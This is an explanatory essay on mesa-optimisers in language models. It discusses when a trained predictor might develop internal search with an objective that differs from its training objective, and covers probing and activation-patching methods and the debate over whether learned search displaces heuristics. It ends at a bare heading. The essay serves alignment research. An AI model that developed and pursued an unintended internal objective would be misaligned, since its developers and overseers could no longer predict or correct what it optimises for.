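# Mesa-optimisers in predictive models: when learned search could arise and displace other solutions

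## What a mesa-optimiser inside a predictor would be

A mesa-optimiser is a trained model, or part of one, that searches through options for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), mainly with reinforcement learning in mind, in which a program learns to act by trial and reward. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin instead as predictors, trained only to give good probabilities for the next piece of text. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, think that a search could still form inside a predictor and displace the simpler rules around it. Whether that is plausible depends on how predictors work and on what counts as a search, which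 is harder to say than the definition suggests.

### How a predictor learns

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training compares these estimates with existing text.

Suppose the text consists of directions around five towns, A, B, C, D and E. The towns lie on a ring, with a road from each to the next and one from E back to A. A typical line is "A to C: A, B, C". That route uses two roads, while the route through E and D uses three. Of the lines for this trip, 80% go through B and 20% go through E. After "A to C: A", the predictor must give probabilities for the next town.

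The cross-entropy loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the token that came next. A predictor that puts 0.8 on B and 0.2 on E has a loss of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 on lines that continue with B, and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 on lines that continue with E. If 80% of lines continue with B and 20% with E, its average loss is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 ≈ 0.50. A predictor that put 0.99 on B and 0.01 on E, as if everyone took the shorter way, would average about 0.93. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the text, detours included, because the loss has no term that rewards predicting short routes.

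Gradient descent is the usual way to lower the loss. For each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), it calculates how a small change would affect the loss on a batch of text. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many batches. No programmer specifies how the network should arrive at B, so anyone who wants to know its method has to discover it afterwards.

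Most current language models are transformers. In these, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, every token position carries a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention part of that layer has added its output. Attention mainly moves and combines information across positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the numbers inside the network during that run are called activations.

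An ordinary transformer uses the same number of layers for easy and hard predictions. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 post written at the alignment company Conjecture, argues that this puts a hard limit on the number of sequential computing steps within a prediction. For example, a ten-layer network that followed a route one road per layer could not reach the end of an eleven-road route. The post also argues that, because layers do not share weights, training has to build a subroutine separately at every depth where the network needs it. A model that writes text can partly get round the limit on steps, since each token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass, but the limit still applies within each pass.

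### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans, strategies or similar elements for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights. It is the base optimiser, and the criterion it uses, cross-entropy loss for a predictor, is the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion its search uses is the mesa-objective.

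The base objective and the mesa-objective need not resemble each other. A network trained on the five towns might internally compute which route has the fewest roads, then assign a probability of 0.8 to the first town on that route and 0.2 to the other neighbour. Its loss would be as low as the text allows. The base objective would be to match the text, while the mesa-objective would be to minimise the number of roads, which no programmer specified.

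Whether a system is a mesa-optimiser depends on how it works internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no procedure to do so; its designer did the optimising. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the objective an observer would infer from a system's behaviour alone, and even a bottle cap has a trivial one. A mesa-optimiser is a network whose own algorithm is a form of optimisation, and they warn against picturing it as a small agent inside the network.

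If a mesa-optimiser is defined by its internal algorithm, nobody can identify one from its outputs alone. Daniel Filan pressed Hubinger on this on the podcast AXRP, suggesting that a behavioural definition might be easier to reason about because gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour. Hubinger agreed about the selection, but replied that a model with an internal search and a model with a bundle of heuristics can behave identically throughout training and then differently in new situations, so nobody can tell them apart by their behaviour in training.

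### A table, a rule and a search on the same map

The ring of towns shows what he meant. There are twenty possible trips (five starting points, four destinations each), and at least three kinds of network could give the shorter way around the ring for every trip.

One network holds a lookup table with twenty entries, such as "at A, going to C: B". Hubinger and colleagues say that a model which learns the right output for each input independently will never be a mesa-optimiser. Another holds a stored rule: if the destination is one or two places further on in the alphabet, counting A as the letter after E, step forward; otherwise step back. This rule is far more compact than the table, but it doesn't compare routes. The third network searches through routes. For the trip from A to C, it generates A–B–C and A–E–D–C, counts two roads in the first and three in the second, selects the shorter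 one and outputs its first stop, B.

If the input also lists which roads are open, and the road between B and C is closed, the table and the rule still give B, which is now a dead end. The search rejects A–B–C because that route no longer reaches C, and gives E. If the road is instead open but slow, taking five hours while every other road takes one, the route through B takes six hours and the route through E takes three. The same search then gives E if it adds up hours instead of counting roads.

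A correct answer when a road is closed does not prove that a network searches, though. A bigger table could cover closures with twenty more entries for each closed road, so the answer is evidence of search only if the training text never covered that closure. Search also takes more computation than the table, which needs a single step. The network has to hold two routes at once and follow each road by road, all within a fixed number of layers. Whether training tends to favour search despite this is a separate dispute.

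### Where the definition blurs

Real networks are harder to classify than the three above. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski responds to the 2019 definition by arguing that "optimiser" covers two clusters of things. A selection process can produce any option in its space, get a score for it and try again, and only the final choice matters. A control process has only one path, so each action affects what it can do next. For example, a heat-seeking missile adjusts its course from its sensor readings as it flies. A thermostat is a simpler controller that corrects the temperature without comparing alternatives.

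The 2019 definition covers selection but not control. Demski thinks this "isn't obviously right", because a powerful controller might push hard towards a bad outcome with no search inside it. A controller can also contain a selection process. A chess program is a controller because it cannot take back a move in the game, but it chooses each move by selecting among moves it has simulated. Demski presents the distinction as a rough one, and tries several ways to make it exact but is satisfied with none.

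Another difficulty is that many computations narrow down possibilities without searching. *Searching for Search* gives the example of an image classifier, which starts from an enormous range of possible images and, layer by layer, converges on one label. Few people would call this the kind of optimisation they worry about. The network seems to lack any stage at which it generates alternatives and scores them.

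But a genuine search may not propose complete alternatives either. People planning a long trip tend to settle the constraints first (there must be a flight, so they must get to the airport), and much of this planning applies to any destination. A chess player looks for the threat that any good move has to answer. A network that searched in this way would hold threats or halfway points in its activations, so a researcher looking there for whole routes would find none. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a 2024 follow-up, lists ten operations that a search might combine, including generating, eliminating, evaluating, merging and selecting. It defines search broadly enough to cover all the combinations, but says that this definition is useless for identifying search in a network. It recommends looking for the separate operations instead.

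*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, which came out of a training programme for alignment researchers, goes further and expects no clean cases, at least in architectures like today's. It points out that the 2019 definition, taken literally, might apply to any attention layer, since attention scans many inputs and reweights them. It compares a real network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to search and relies on habits shaped by years of slower searching. A transformer that used each layer for one step of a textbook tree search would probably play worse than one that filled its layers with heuristics. So the post expects messy stacks of heuristics with some search-like parts, which gradually increase as models grow.

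The post also predicts that transformers trained on small knapsack problems (choose the most valuable items within a weight limit) will not rediscover the standard recursive or step-by-step solutions, and it predicts the same for networks trained on mazes or chess. One reader replied that he would expect a network to learn the step-by-step solution if it had more layers than the weight limit had units. That seems the right place to disagree, because an experimenter can test it by varying the depth of the network and the size of the problem.

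If the gradual view is correct, there will often be no yes-or-no answer to whether a network is a mesa-optimiser. But the table and the search still output different towns when a road closes, and we can describe a mixture of the two by saying which parts of a search it has.

### Four questions about a network

The definition breaks up into questions that experiments can take one at a time.

| Question | A yes, on the map of five towns | What a yes leaves open |
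|---|---|---|
| Does the network represent future states? | Its activations contain the town after next | The information may have no effect on the output |
| Do those representations cause the output? | Changing the later town inside the network changes the first step | The network may follow one remembered route |
| Does it compare several candidates? | It holds the routes through B and through E, and the better score decides | The scoring may work for one objective only |
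| Can the target be changed? | A new destination or criterion, set inside the network, gives the right first step | The change may work only for familiar kinds of target |

A network that represents a later state and uses it to choose the present step is looking ahead. It isn't necessarily searching, because it may represent only one continuation. It meets the 2019 definition if it compares several. A target that can be changed is a stronger property than comparison, because it suggests that the objective is separate from the search procedure. *Searching for Search* predicts this separation in any general-purpose search.

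Two of these are easy to attribute to a model on too little evidence. Every predictor gives probabilities to many next tokens, and the table could also put 0.8 on B and 0.2 on E, so those numbers alone don't show that the model compares candidates. We also need evidence that each town's score depends on where the town leads. The table would also change its answer if someone changed the destination from C to D, so a correct response to a new target is good evidence only if training never paired that target with that map.

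### Probes and activation patching

The standard tool for studying what a network represents is the probe. A researcher freezes the network, runs it on many inputs and records the activations at some layer. She then trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as the town after next, from those activations, and tests it on inputs she held back. High accuracy means that the information can be decoded from that layer.

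A probe could find the town after next in a network's activations even if the network did no search. On the trip from A to C, that town is C, which is also the destination named in the input, so the probe would find it in a network that merely carried the destination along. *Searching for Search* describes the same worry about AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. Researchers could predict "king safety" in chess from its activations, but the probe might have been picking up the number of pieces on the board, which tends to correlate with king safety.

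Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network can hold information that is useless for its task. Their networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One version of the task used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe still recovered tense from a network trained on this version with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% for a matching network trained on an equal amount of unrestricted data. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word representations that the networks started with. Accuracy was 61.4% for networks of the same design that started with random representations and were trained on the ordinary task.

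Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews work in which researchers removed properties such as parts of speech from a network's activations. The network's performance did not necessarily fall much, even when probes had read the property well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats probes as a source of hypotheses that need an intervention to confirm them. A failed probe also proves little, because the network may hold the information in a form the probe cannot detect.

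Activation patching is the usual intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites some activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the output moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, any shift comes from information about the landmark.

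On the ring, the saved run could be "A to C", where the shorter way starts with B, and the second run could be "A to D", where it starts with E. The measure might be the network's raw score for B minus its raw score for E. Suppose the difference is +3 in the saved run, −3 in the second run and +1 after the patch. The patch has then closed (1 + 3) / (3 + 3), or two thirds, of the gap.

Copying activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the results can differ. If the behaviour needs both of two components, restoring only one does not bring it back, and if either is enough, breaking only one has no visible effect. Some language models have backup components that become active when researchers disable the usual ones,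 which makes the usual ones look less important than they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that a successful patch does not show that the patched activation is the only cause, and a failed patch does not show that it is irrelevant. Results also depend on how researchers corrupt the input and which measure they choose, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found.

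Patching can also give misleading evidence of search. By the last layers, any network about to output B will represent B in its activations, and copying that representation into another run will produce B whether the network used a table, a rule or a search. To show look-ahead, the patch has to change what the network represents about the later town, at a layer before the first step is settled. To show comparison, the patch has to change one route's score without changing the other's, and the output should switch at the point where the altered route becomes the better one.

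## The argument that search replaces stored heuristics, and the case against it

A table, a rule and a search can all give the same first steps on the map of five towns. The argument that training would still end up with the search has four parts.

1. When the cases vary a lot, a table or set of rules that covers them all has to be long.
2. A search procedure is short, and it also works on cases that never came up in training.
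3. Training favours short solutions, or at least general ones.
4. So once a network contains a search, the search spreads to cases that stored rules used to handle.

Hubinger and colleagues gave heavily hedged versions of the first three steps in 2019, and expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. The fourth step comes from a 2022 forum post. Most of the dispute since then has been about the third step, because the fourth depends on it.

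### How stored rules grow

The table for the ring of five towns has twenty entries. Each entry records one of two neighbours, so the table needs only 20 bits, which is shorter than any search procedure. A ring of 1,000 towns has 999,000 possible trips. If any one of its 1,000 roads may be closed, the table needs an entry for each trip with each road closed, or about a billion bits, while the instructions for comparing two routes are hardly longer than before.

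However, a short rule can sometimes replace a long table without search. On a ring, this rule handles closures: take the shorter way unless the closed road lies on it. Search has the advantage only where no short rule covers the cases, as may happen on an irregular map with many closures. Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction with games. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a trained model doesn't need search for that game. Chess, Go and shogi branch into so many positions that the best programs of the time used hand-written tree search.

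Their example of compression is a model trained to solve a single long maze. A list of every turn has a long description, while an algorithm for solving any maze has a fairly short one. If training pushed hard enough for short descriptions, it might therefore produce a general maze solver from one maze. A classifier trained on random noise couldn't be compressed this way, because noise has no structure for a shorter procedure to exploit.

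### Tuning in training or searching at run time

Hubinger and colleagues also compare optimisation done during training with optimisation done by the trained network as it runs. They measure both in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking one option out of 1,024 takes ten bits. It is less obvious how to count the halvings in gradient descent. In a comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of that part of the paper, one reader suggested using minus the logarithm of the fraction of all weight settings that reach an equally low loss.

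In their toy model, an environment contains N kinds of instance, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits of optimisation. To build a network that can do x bits of optimisation of its own on each instance, training has to spend f(x) of those bits. It spreads the rest over all N kinds, whereas the network can put its x bits into whichever instance it has in front of it. Each instance therefore receives

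(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. For a smooth f whose slope keeps rising, that is the point where f′(x) = N, as long as the budget stretches that far. In other words, one more bit of search is worth building if it costs training fewer than N bits.

Suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x².

| Kinds of instance (N) | Bits per instance from tuning alone | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per instance with that search |
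|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 10 | 505 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

With 20 kinds of instance, search adds 1%. With 200, it doubles the total, and building it uses up the whole budget, so x stops at 100. The first row would change if search were useless until training had used 200 bits to build a first working version. For 20 kinds, that would be 10 bits per instance, more than the 5 bits that search adds.

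The model omits several things that matter for predictors. It assumes that f does not depend on N, so a search is equally hard to build however varied its instances are. One reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* called this "blatantly false", because an efficient search needs knowledge of its domain. For example, deciding whether a logical formula can be true is hard in general but easy if every clause has only two terms, and a solver has to contain the method that exploits this. The reply was that f does vary, but environments probably differ more in how much optimisation they need than in how hard an optimiser is to build.

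Another reader objected that real tasks do not need completely distinct policies, since GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with the same prediction policy. I expect this objection to matter more for text than the problem with f does. The twenty trips on the small ring share one rule, so they behave much more like one kind of instance than twenty.

Hubinger and colleagues also note that the computing power available at run time limits x. This limit may be low. A network that did 50 bits of optimisation by plain enumeration would have to examine 2⁵⁰ options, about a million billion, in one forward pass. It would need a much more efficient search to come close to the amounts in the lower rows.

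### The conditions for mesa-optimisation

The conditions in the 2019 paper cover both the task and the training process. The right-hand column below shows how each one applies to an ordinary transformer trained on text.

| Condition | Expected effect on learned search | In an ordinary transformer trained on text |
|---|---|---|
| Varied instances | Favours it, because search adapts to each instance | Text varies greatly, but many instances share rules |
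| A complex policy with common structure | Favours it, as a compressed form of the policy | True of some text, such as records of games |
| Human behaviour in the data | Favours it, if modelling planners takes planning machinery | People wrote much of the text |
| A path of steady improvement towards it | Necessary, because gradient descent moves in small steps | Unknown |
| Large model capacity | Favours it, because more algorithms fit | Many weights, but a fixed number of layers |
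| Bias towards simple solutions | Favours it, if simple means short | Disputed |
| Penalty on running time | Disfavours it, because ready-made heuristics run faster | The number of layers caps running time |
| Memory that carries over between steps | Favours it, by giving the computation more time | Earlier tokens serve as memory, but each pass has the same depth |
| Indirect specification, as when DNA specifies a brain | Favours it, by forcing compression | Absent, since gradient descent sets the weights directly |
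| A search written by programmers | Reduces the need for a learned one | Usually absent |

The argument depends on gradient descent having a steady path to search, with prediction improving along the way. Half of a route search may not help. A network that generates routes but cannot yet score them predicts no better than before, so gradient descent would not favour developing that first half. Hubinger and colleagues say that much of an optimisation algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves.

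The condition about human behaviour is the most relevant to text. People plan, so a good predictor of what they write may have to represent planning, and it could then reuse that machinery to plan for itself. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* pointed out that being able to reason about photosynthesis does not enable a system to photosynthesise, and that even the machinery for reasoning about arithmetic may differ from the machinery for doing a sum. The reader allowed that optimising might be an exception because it is so generic. The paper also suggests that predicting human behaviour might require running something like human judgement inside the model. One participant in the discussion thought this more likely the closer a task is to something distinctly human, such as writing fiction or judging court cases, but called the argument "pretty speculative".

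A preference for short programs favours search, but a preference for short running times disfavours it. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logical circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. The main question is whether a real network is more like the shortest program or the smallest circuit.

### The handover condition

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* (2022), a post by the forum user orthonormal, proposes how a search could displace rules that already work. The post starts from grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a general solution. Orthonormal imagines a reinforcement learner that has memorised a complex policy and keeps training under a mild pressure towards simplicity. A search circuit appears in the network, and at first it agrees with the memorised policy only in a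 few straightforward situations.

That can be enough. For a set of cases S on which the search gives the right outputs, the condition for a handover is

bits in the stored policy for S > bits in the search circuit + bits in the rule that picks out S.

If this holds, replacing what the network had stored for S with the search makes the network simpler without changing its outputs. The comparison also applies to a predictor if "the right outputs" means the same probabilities as before.

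Suppose a network predicts routes on a large, irregular map using stored rules that take 1,510 bits: 900 for trips with a road closed, 350 for trips with slow roads, 60 for trips with every road open, and 200 for trips where people habitually take a longer route. A circuit that finds the route with the fewest roads would take 400 bits.

| Trips | Stored policy | What search needs | Handover? | Total afterwards |
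|---|---|---|---|---|
| A road closed | 900 bits | 400 for the circuit, 30 for the rule | Yes | 1,040 bits |
| Slow roads | 350 bits | 60 to count hours, 40 for the rule | Yes | 790 bits |
| Every road open | 60 bits | 10 for the rule | Yes | 740 bits |
| Habitual detours | 200 bits | Search gives the wrong route | No | 740 bits |

The slow roads alone would not justify a search, because 400 + 60 + 40 bits is more than 350. They justify one only because the network already has the search circuit for the closures. The same is true of the open roads, where the stored rule was already very short. Once the circuit exists for the hardest cases, the others need only the bits for a rule that sends them to it. I think this is the most persuasive version of the displacement argument, because it doesn't require the search to be better than the rules at everything. Displacement would stop at the habitual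 detours, which stay in storage because people do not choose them by the criterion that the search uses.

A commenter on *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* doubted that grokking supplies the mechanism, because the experiments differ materially from the training of large language models. He drew a weaker lesson from them, that general solutions often exist but need many components to fit together, and that training tends to favour these solutions when there is enough data. The condition does not depend on grokking, but it does require some pressure in training that favours a 740-bit solution over a 1,510-bit one.

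### General-purpose search

The example assumed that one circuit could serve several kinds of trip. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that training would favour a circuit with much wider uses. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It need not solve every problem that anyone can state.

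Such a process is retargetable, meaning that the same machinery works for different goals. A route-finder, for example, accepts any start and any destination. Retargeting is useful even to a system with only one final goal, because hard problems break up into smaller problems of the same type. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can first use the same procedure to find a way from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A search that was hard-coded for Seattle could not do that. Wentworth therefore expects compactness to favour one reusable module over many hard-coded optimisers.

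He also tries to explain how a general search could be fast. Trying whole plans at random takes too long when there are many of them, so an efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics seem to be specialised. One general way to produce them is to relax the problem by dropping some of its constraints and solving what is left. In a maze, a solver can ignore the walls. The shortest path is then a straight line to the exit, and the solver can use the length of that line to decide which openings to try first. Someone planning a shopping trip can start with the free slots in her calendar and think about the shop later.

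These heuristics depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with most road trips, whatever the destination, and a free calendar slot matters as much for a dentist appointment as for a shopping trip. A network could therefore store them once and use them for many goals, which again saves bits.

Wentworth gives his own argument that training rewards such savings. If a policy needs only some of a network's parameters, the rest can take any values without changing the behaviour. More settings of the weights then produce that policy, so training is more likely to land on one of them.

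### A fixed budget of computation

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov disputes the third step of the argument. Description length ignores how long a program takes to run. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is perhaps the shortest sorting program, but it would need about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items. Human programmers often accept a slow program because it is short and their time is expensive. Vendrov suspects that people expect search inside networks because they imagine training works like such a programmer.

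Gradient descent works under different constraints. Vendrov describes a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answer within those limits, which are the same whether the weights encode a short procedure or an enormous collection of rules. Any computation used to generate and score candidates could instead have run a better set of heuristics.

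In the invented map, the network gives the same probabilities before and after the handovers, so its loss is the same. If training lowers only the loss, the saving of 770 bits does not push gradient descent towards the change.

Training usually includes some pressure towards simplicity, but it may not be pressure towards a short description. Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight a little at each step and so favours networks whose weights have a small sum of squares. These networks don't necessarily have short descriptions. A million weights that all equal 1 have a sum of squares of a million, yet "all ones" describes them completely. A million weights of 0.001 with random signs have a sum of squares of 1, but listing the signs takes a million bits.

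Hubinger had offered a different kind of evidence for a simplicity bias in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019). In some experiments, networks kept getting better at new data as researchers enlarged them beyond the size needed to fit the training data perfectly. Since the larger networks could not fit the training data any better, he concluded that they must have found simpler solutions. A commenter replied that "simple" was being used for two different properties, smoothness and having a short description. A random walk is smooth but takes a long description, while a tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. If gradient descent favours smooth functions, its solutions may be compressible, as search is, without otherwise resembling search.

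Smoothness might even count against search. When a road closes on the ring, the right first step jumps from B to E, so a small change in the input has to produce a large change in the output. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025) examines tasks where neural networks' usual bias towards simple functions might be harmful. The researchers included algorithmic tasks because they suspected these need sharp transitions, and they developed a way to learn a network's activation functions (the nonlinear functions applied at each layer) from the data instead of using the standard ones. If they are right about algorithmic tasks, step three cannot rest on a general appeal to simplicity.

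The argument about the number of weight settings is harder to settle. In the comments under Wentworth's post, Vendrov argued that if good policies left most parameters free, engineers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. In practice, he said in 2022, performance collapsed after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that weights have a great deal of freedom even if only half of the directions in which they can move make no difference, and that a free direction need not correspond to a single weight that an engineer could delete. He also reported calculations suggesting that networks with fewer independent internal features have more room to vary. Vendrov agreed that he would have to reconsider if weight decay and description length exert roughly the same pressure.

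### Generality without brevity

Part of the argument holds even if gradient descent does not favour short solutions. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on Wentworth's post, noted that systems often face situations for which they could not have memorised a response, and that developers already train models largely on examples that do not repeat. If most maps in the training text are new, stored routes give poor predictions, so a network that searches has a lower loss on that text.

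Vendrov accepts that training might select search in domains such as random mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. The disagreement is then about how much of the real world resembles a random maze. Showing that the world is varied wouldn't settle it, because varied cases may still share rules.

As one reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argued, search also has trouble with new cases unless the system can work out which options it has, what each would lead to and how good that would be. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of its games because the rules were built in. Developers did not use the AlphaZero approach for the video games Dota and StarCraft, and in this reader's view the trained networks did well with most of the optimising done in training. Even AlphaZero seems to rely heavily on stored heuristics. In the same discussion, a defender of the paper put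 its strength without tree search at about International Master level, which is very good but not superhuman.

Variety favours search most clearly where a network can predict consequences well but cannot guess good options directly. Both conditions hold when the network has to find a route on an unfamiliar map and is given a list of open roads. In a conversation between strangers, a network may guess the next sentence well but predict poorly where each alternative would lead.

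### A separate copy of the loop in every layer

A search program is short largely because it loops. It can state the instructions for following a road once and then run them a thousand times. An ordinary transformer cannot do this within a forward pass because its layers do not share weights. A comment under *Inductive biases stick around* points out that each round of a sequential loop therefore needs its own weights, which removes the saving that the compression argument relies on.

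In the invented example, suppose that the 400 bits encode only one round of extending and comparing routes, and that the trips need eight rounds. With shared weights, the circuit still takes 400 bits. With separate weights, it takes 3,200 bits, more than the 1,310 bits needed to store the rules for all the trips that search could handle, so the handover condition now fails for every group of trips and for all of them together.

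According to the comment, gradient descent also does not coordinate the copies, because it adjusts each weight according to its local effect on the loss. A transformer does apply the same weights at every token position, but in parallel, so the output of one application does not feed into the next at the same layer.

This seems to me a stronger objection than the general one about computation, because step two assumes that search has a short description, and this objection removes that assumption. But a search that extends many routes at once needs fewer rounds than one that follows them in turn, and if every additional round improves some predictions on its own, training could add rounds one at a time. The objection also doesn't apply to recurrent networks, which use the same weights repeatedly. Wentworth's argument from subproblems depends on such repetition. Vendrov replied that recursion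 strengthens the case for search only in recurrent architectures, and transformers are not recurrent.

### Search that relies on heuristics

By this stage, some of the disagreement was about what "search" meant. Vendrov meant a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best, and he considered it more search-like the more candidates it evaluated. By that definition, a person who considers a few dozen possibilities and otherwise relies on analogies is doing little search. Wentworth regarded enumeration as the crudest form of search. He expected advanced search to spend most of its effort on subproblems, constraints and abstractions, as people do.

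The strength of the objection about computation depends on which definition is used. A fixed number of layers allows only a small amount of search if search means enumeration, but might be enough if it means solving a relaxed problem and filling in the details. Oliver Sourbut complained, however, that Wentworth's definition seems to include inverting a matrix to fit a line to data, which gives the best answer directly without weighing alternatives. Sourbut wanted to keep "search" for processes that propose options and evaluate them, even if a good heuristic sometimes makes the first proposal good enough.

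Another reply to Vendrov was that a network might combine the two approaches, learning many heuristics and a search that uses them to narrow its options. Vendrov agreed there is a continuum, but said gradient descent would favour the end nearer to a thermostat. He later moved some way towards Wentworth's view, because the existence of general methods for producing heuristics persuaded him to expect inner algorithms resembling A\*, a standard route-finding method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide what to explore first. He still thought the compression argument was wrong.

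If efficient search needs heuristics, the network would still use rules such as "roads heading towards the destination are usually better" after search took over, contrary to what the four steps suggest. The rules would guide the comparison between routes instead of supplying the answer. A researcher who found them still active therefore could not rule out that search had taken over. She would have to find out whether the rules determine the network's output by themselves or only determine which routes it considers.

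### What would count for each side

The most direct evidence for displacement would come from examining a network throughout training. Suppose it starts with stored rules that give the right route on some group of trips. If disabling those rules later no longer changed its answers on the same trips, but altering one route's internal score did, search would have replaced the rules on those trips. If search appeared only on trips the rules had always got wrong, that would show that learned search is possible, but not that it had displaced anything.

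The timing would also help to distinguish the two versions of step three. If search replaces stored rules because it is shorter, it should take over even where those rules already predict perfectly, and it should do so less readily when researchers remove any pressure towards simplicity from training. If search replaces them because it is more general, it should take over only where it predicts better. In that case the handover condition would be the wrong explanation, whether or not the network ended up using search.

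If Vendrov is right, networks on a fixed budget will mostly keep improving their heuristics, except in domains like random mazes. His view would gain support if a network trained on many irregular maps did well on similar maps but failed when the closures formed an unfamiliar pattern. It would lose support if networks of the same size and depth regularly compared candidates in domains where good heuristics were available.

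Researchers could test the objection about separate layers by training two networks with equal computation per prediction, one that reuses a single block of layers and one that does not. If only the first learned to search, the objection would be right. Evidence for Wentworth's general-purpose search would have to include tests on new targets. In the comments, Nathan Helm-Burger suggested a harder test of whether a system can produce new heuristics for an unfamiliar task or only reuses the few it found in training.

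## GPT-3 and whether next-token training rewards looking ahead

Looking ahead is obviously useful to a network that finds routes, but less obviously useful to one trained on text, because each term in the text network's loss concerns a single token. Forum users debated this in 2020, the year OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. John Maxwell started the debate with a post arguing that such a model would predict better if it learned to run something like beam search internally.

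### Beam search inside a predictor

Beam search extends several partial continuations of a text at once and scores each by the product of its tokens' probabilities. After each step, it keeps only the highest-scoring continuations, up to a fixed number called the beam width.

Maxwell's example was a poem about cheeses in which the most likely next word is "orange". Hardly anything rhymes with "orange", so a program that always wrote the most likely word would get stuck. Beam search would find many good ways to continue from "marigold" and few from "orange".

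Suppose the training data include this poem, and the poet did write "marigold". Maxwell imagined an amplified GPT, which runs beam search using ordinary GPT and mixes the first words of the surviving continuations into ordinary GPT's probabilities. The amplified GPT would give "marigold" a higher probability than ordinary GPT does, and so have a lower loss. Gradient descent would then push the weights towards any computation that made similar predictions, such as an internal beam search. He thought a transformer could implement one, because beam search needs few serial steps and attention already selects high-scoring items and passes them on. The number of layers would still limit how far ahead it could look.

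Maxwell worried that a model might reuse the procedure that helped with poems. Training text also contains chess problems, such as finding how black can win in six moves against the best defence, and the same procedure could search for winning games. He thought one general procedure would take fewer parameters than many special ones, and he feared that a model would then plan in domains where nobody expected it to. But he admitted that learning which words are easy to rhyme might usually be simpler.

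### Predicting fixed text and writing new text

The dead end in Maxwell's example is a problem when writing a poem, but not when predicting one. During training, GPT-3 predicted each token from the real text before it, regardless of its own earlier predictions, a practice called teacher forcing. After training, a program samples a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an unlucky "orange" stays in the poem. If 60% of poets wrote "orange" at that point, the training loss is lowest when the network gives it a probability of 0.6, even if those poems continued badly.

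One participant proposed a test of the difference. An experimenter inserts long runs of a nonsense word, "jrzxd", at random places in the training text. Each "jrzxd" after the first is easy to predict, so a model that accepted a worse prediction now for easier ones later would predict the word too often before a run began. The participant expected that GPT-3 would not do this. If runs start at one position in a thousand, raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.1 adds about 0.10 to the loss at every ordinary position and doesn't make runs more common.

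Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking into the Future* that training a model on single steps of fixed text may leave it short-sighted when it later has to write its own solution. In a Sudoku, for example, a blank cell may seem to allow both 1 and 3 until the solver notices that a later cell has to be 3. Their method feeds the model's activations back into its input for several steps before it outputs a token, and trains those extra steps to predict the tokens that follow. Accuracy on full 9×9 Sudokus rose from 12.5% to 35.5%, but stayed at 12.5% when the model had extra input positions without look-ahead training. On mazes, accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 21.5%. The Sudoku result suggests that ordinary next-token training had not taught the model to look ahead well.

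### The probability of "an"

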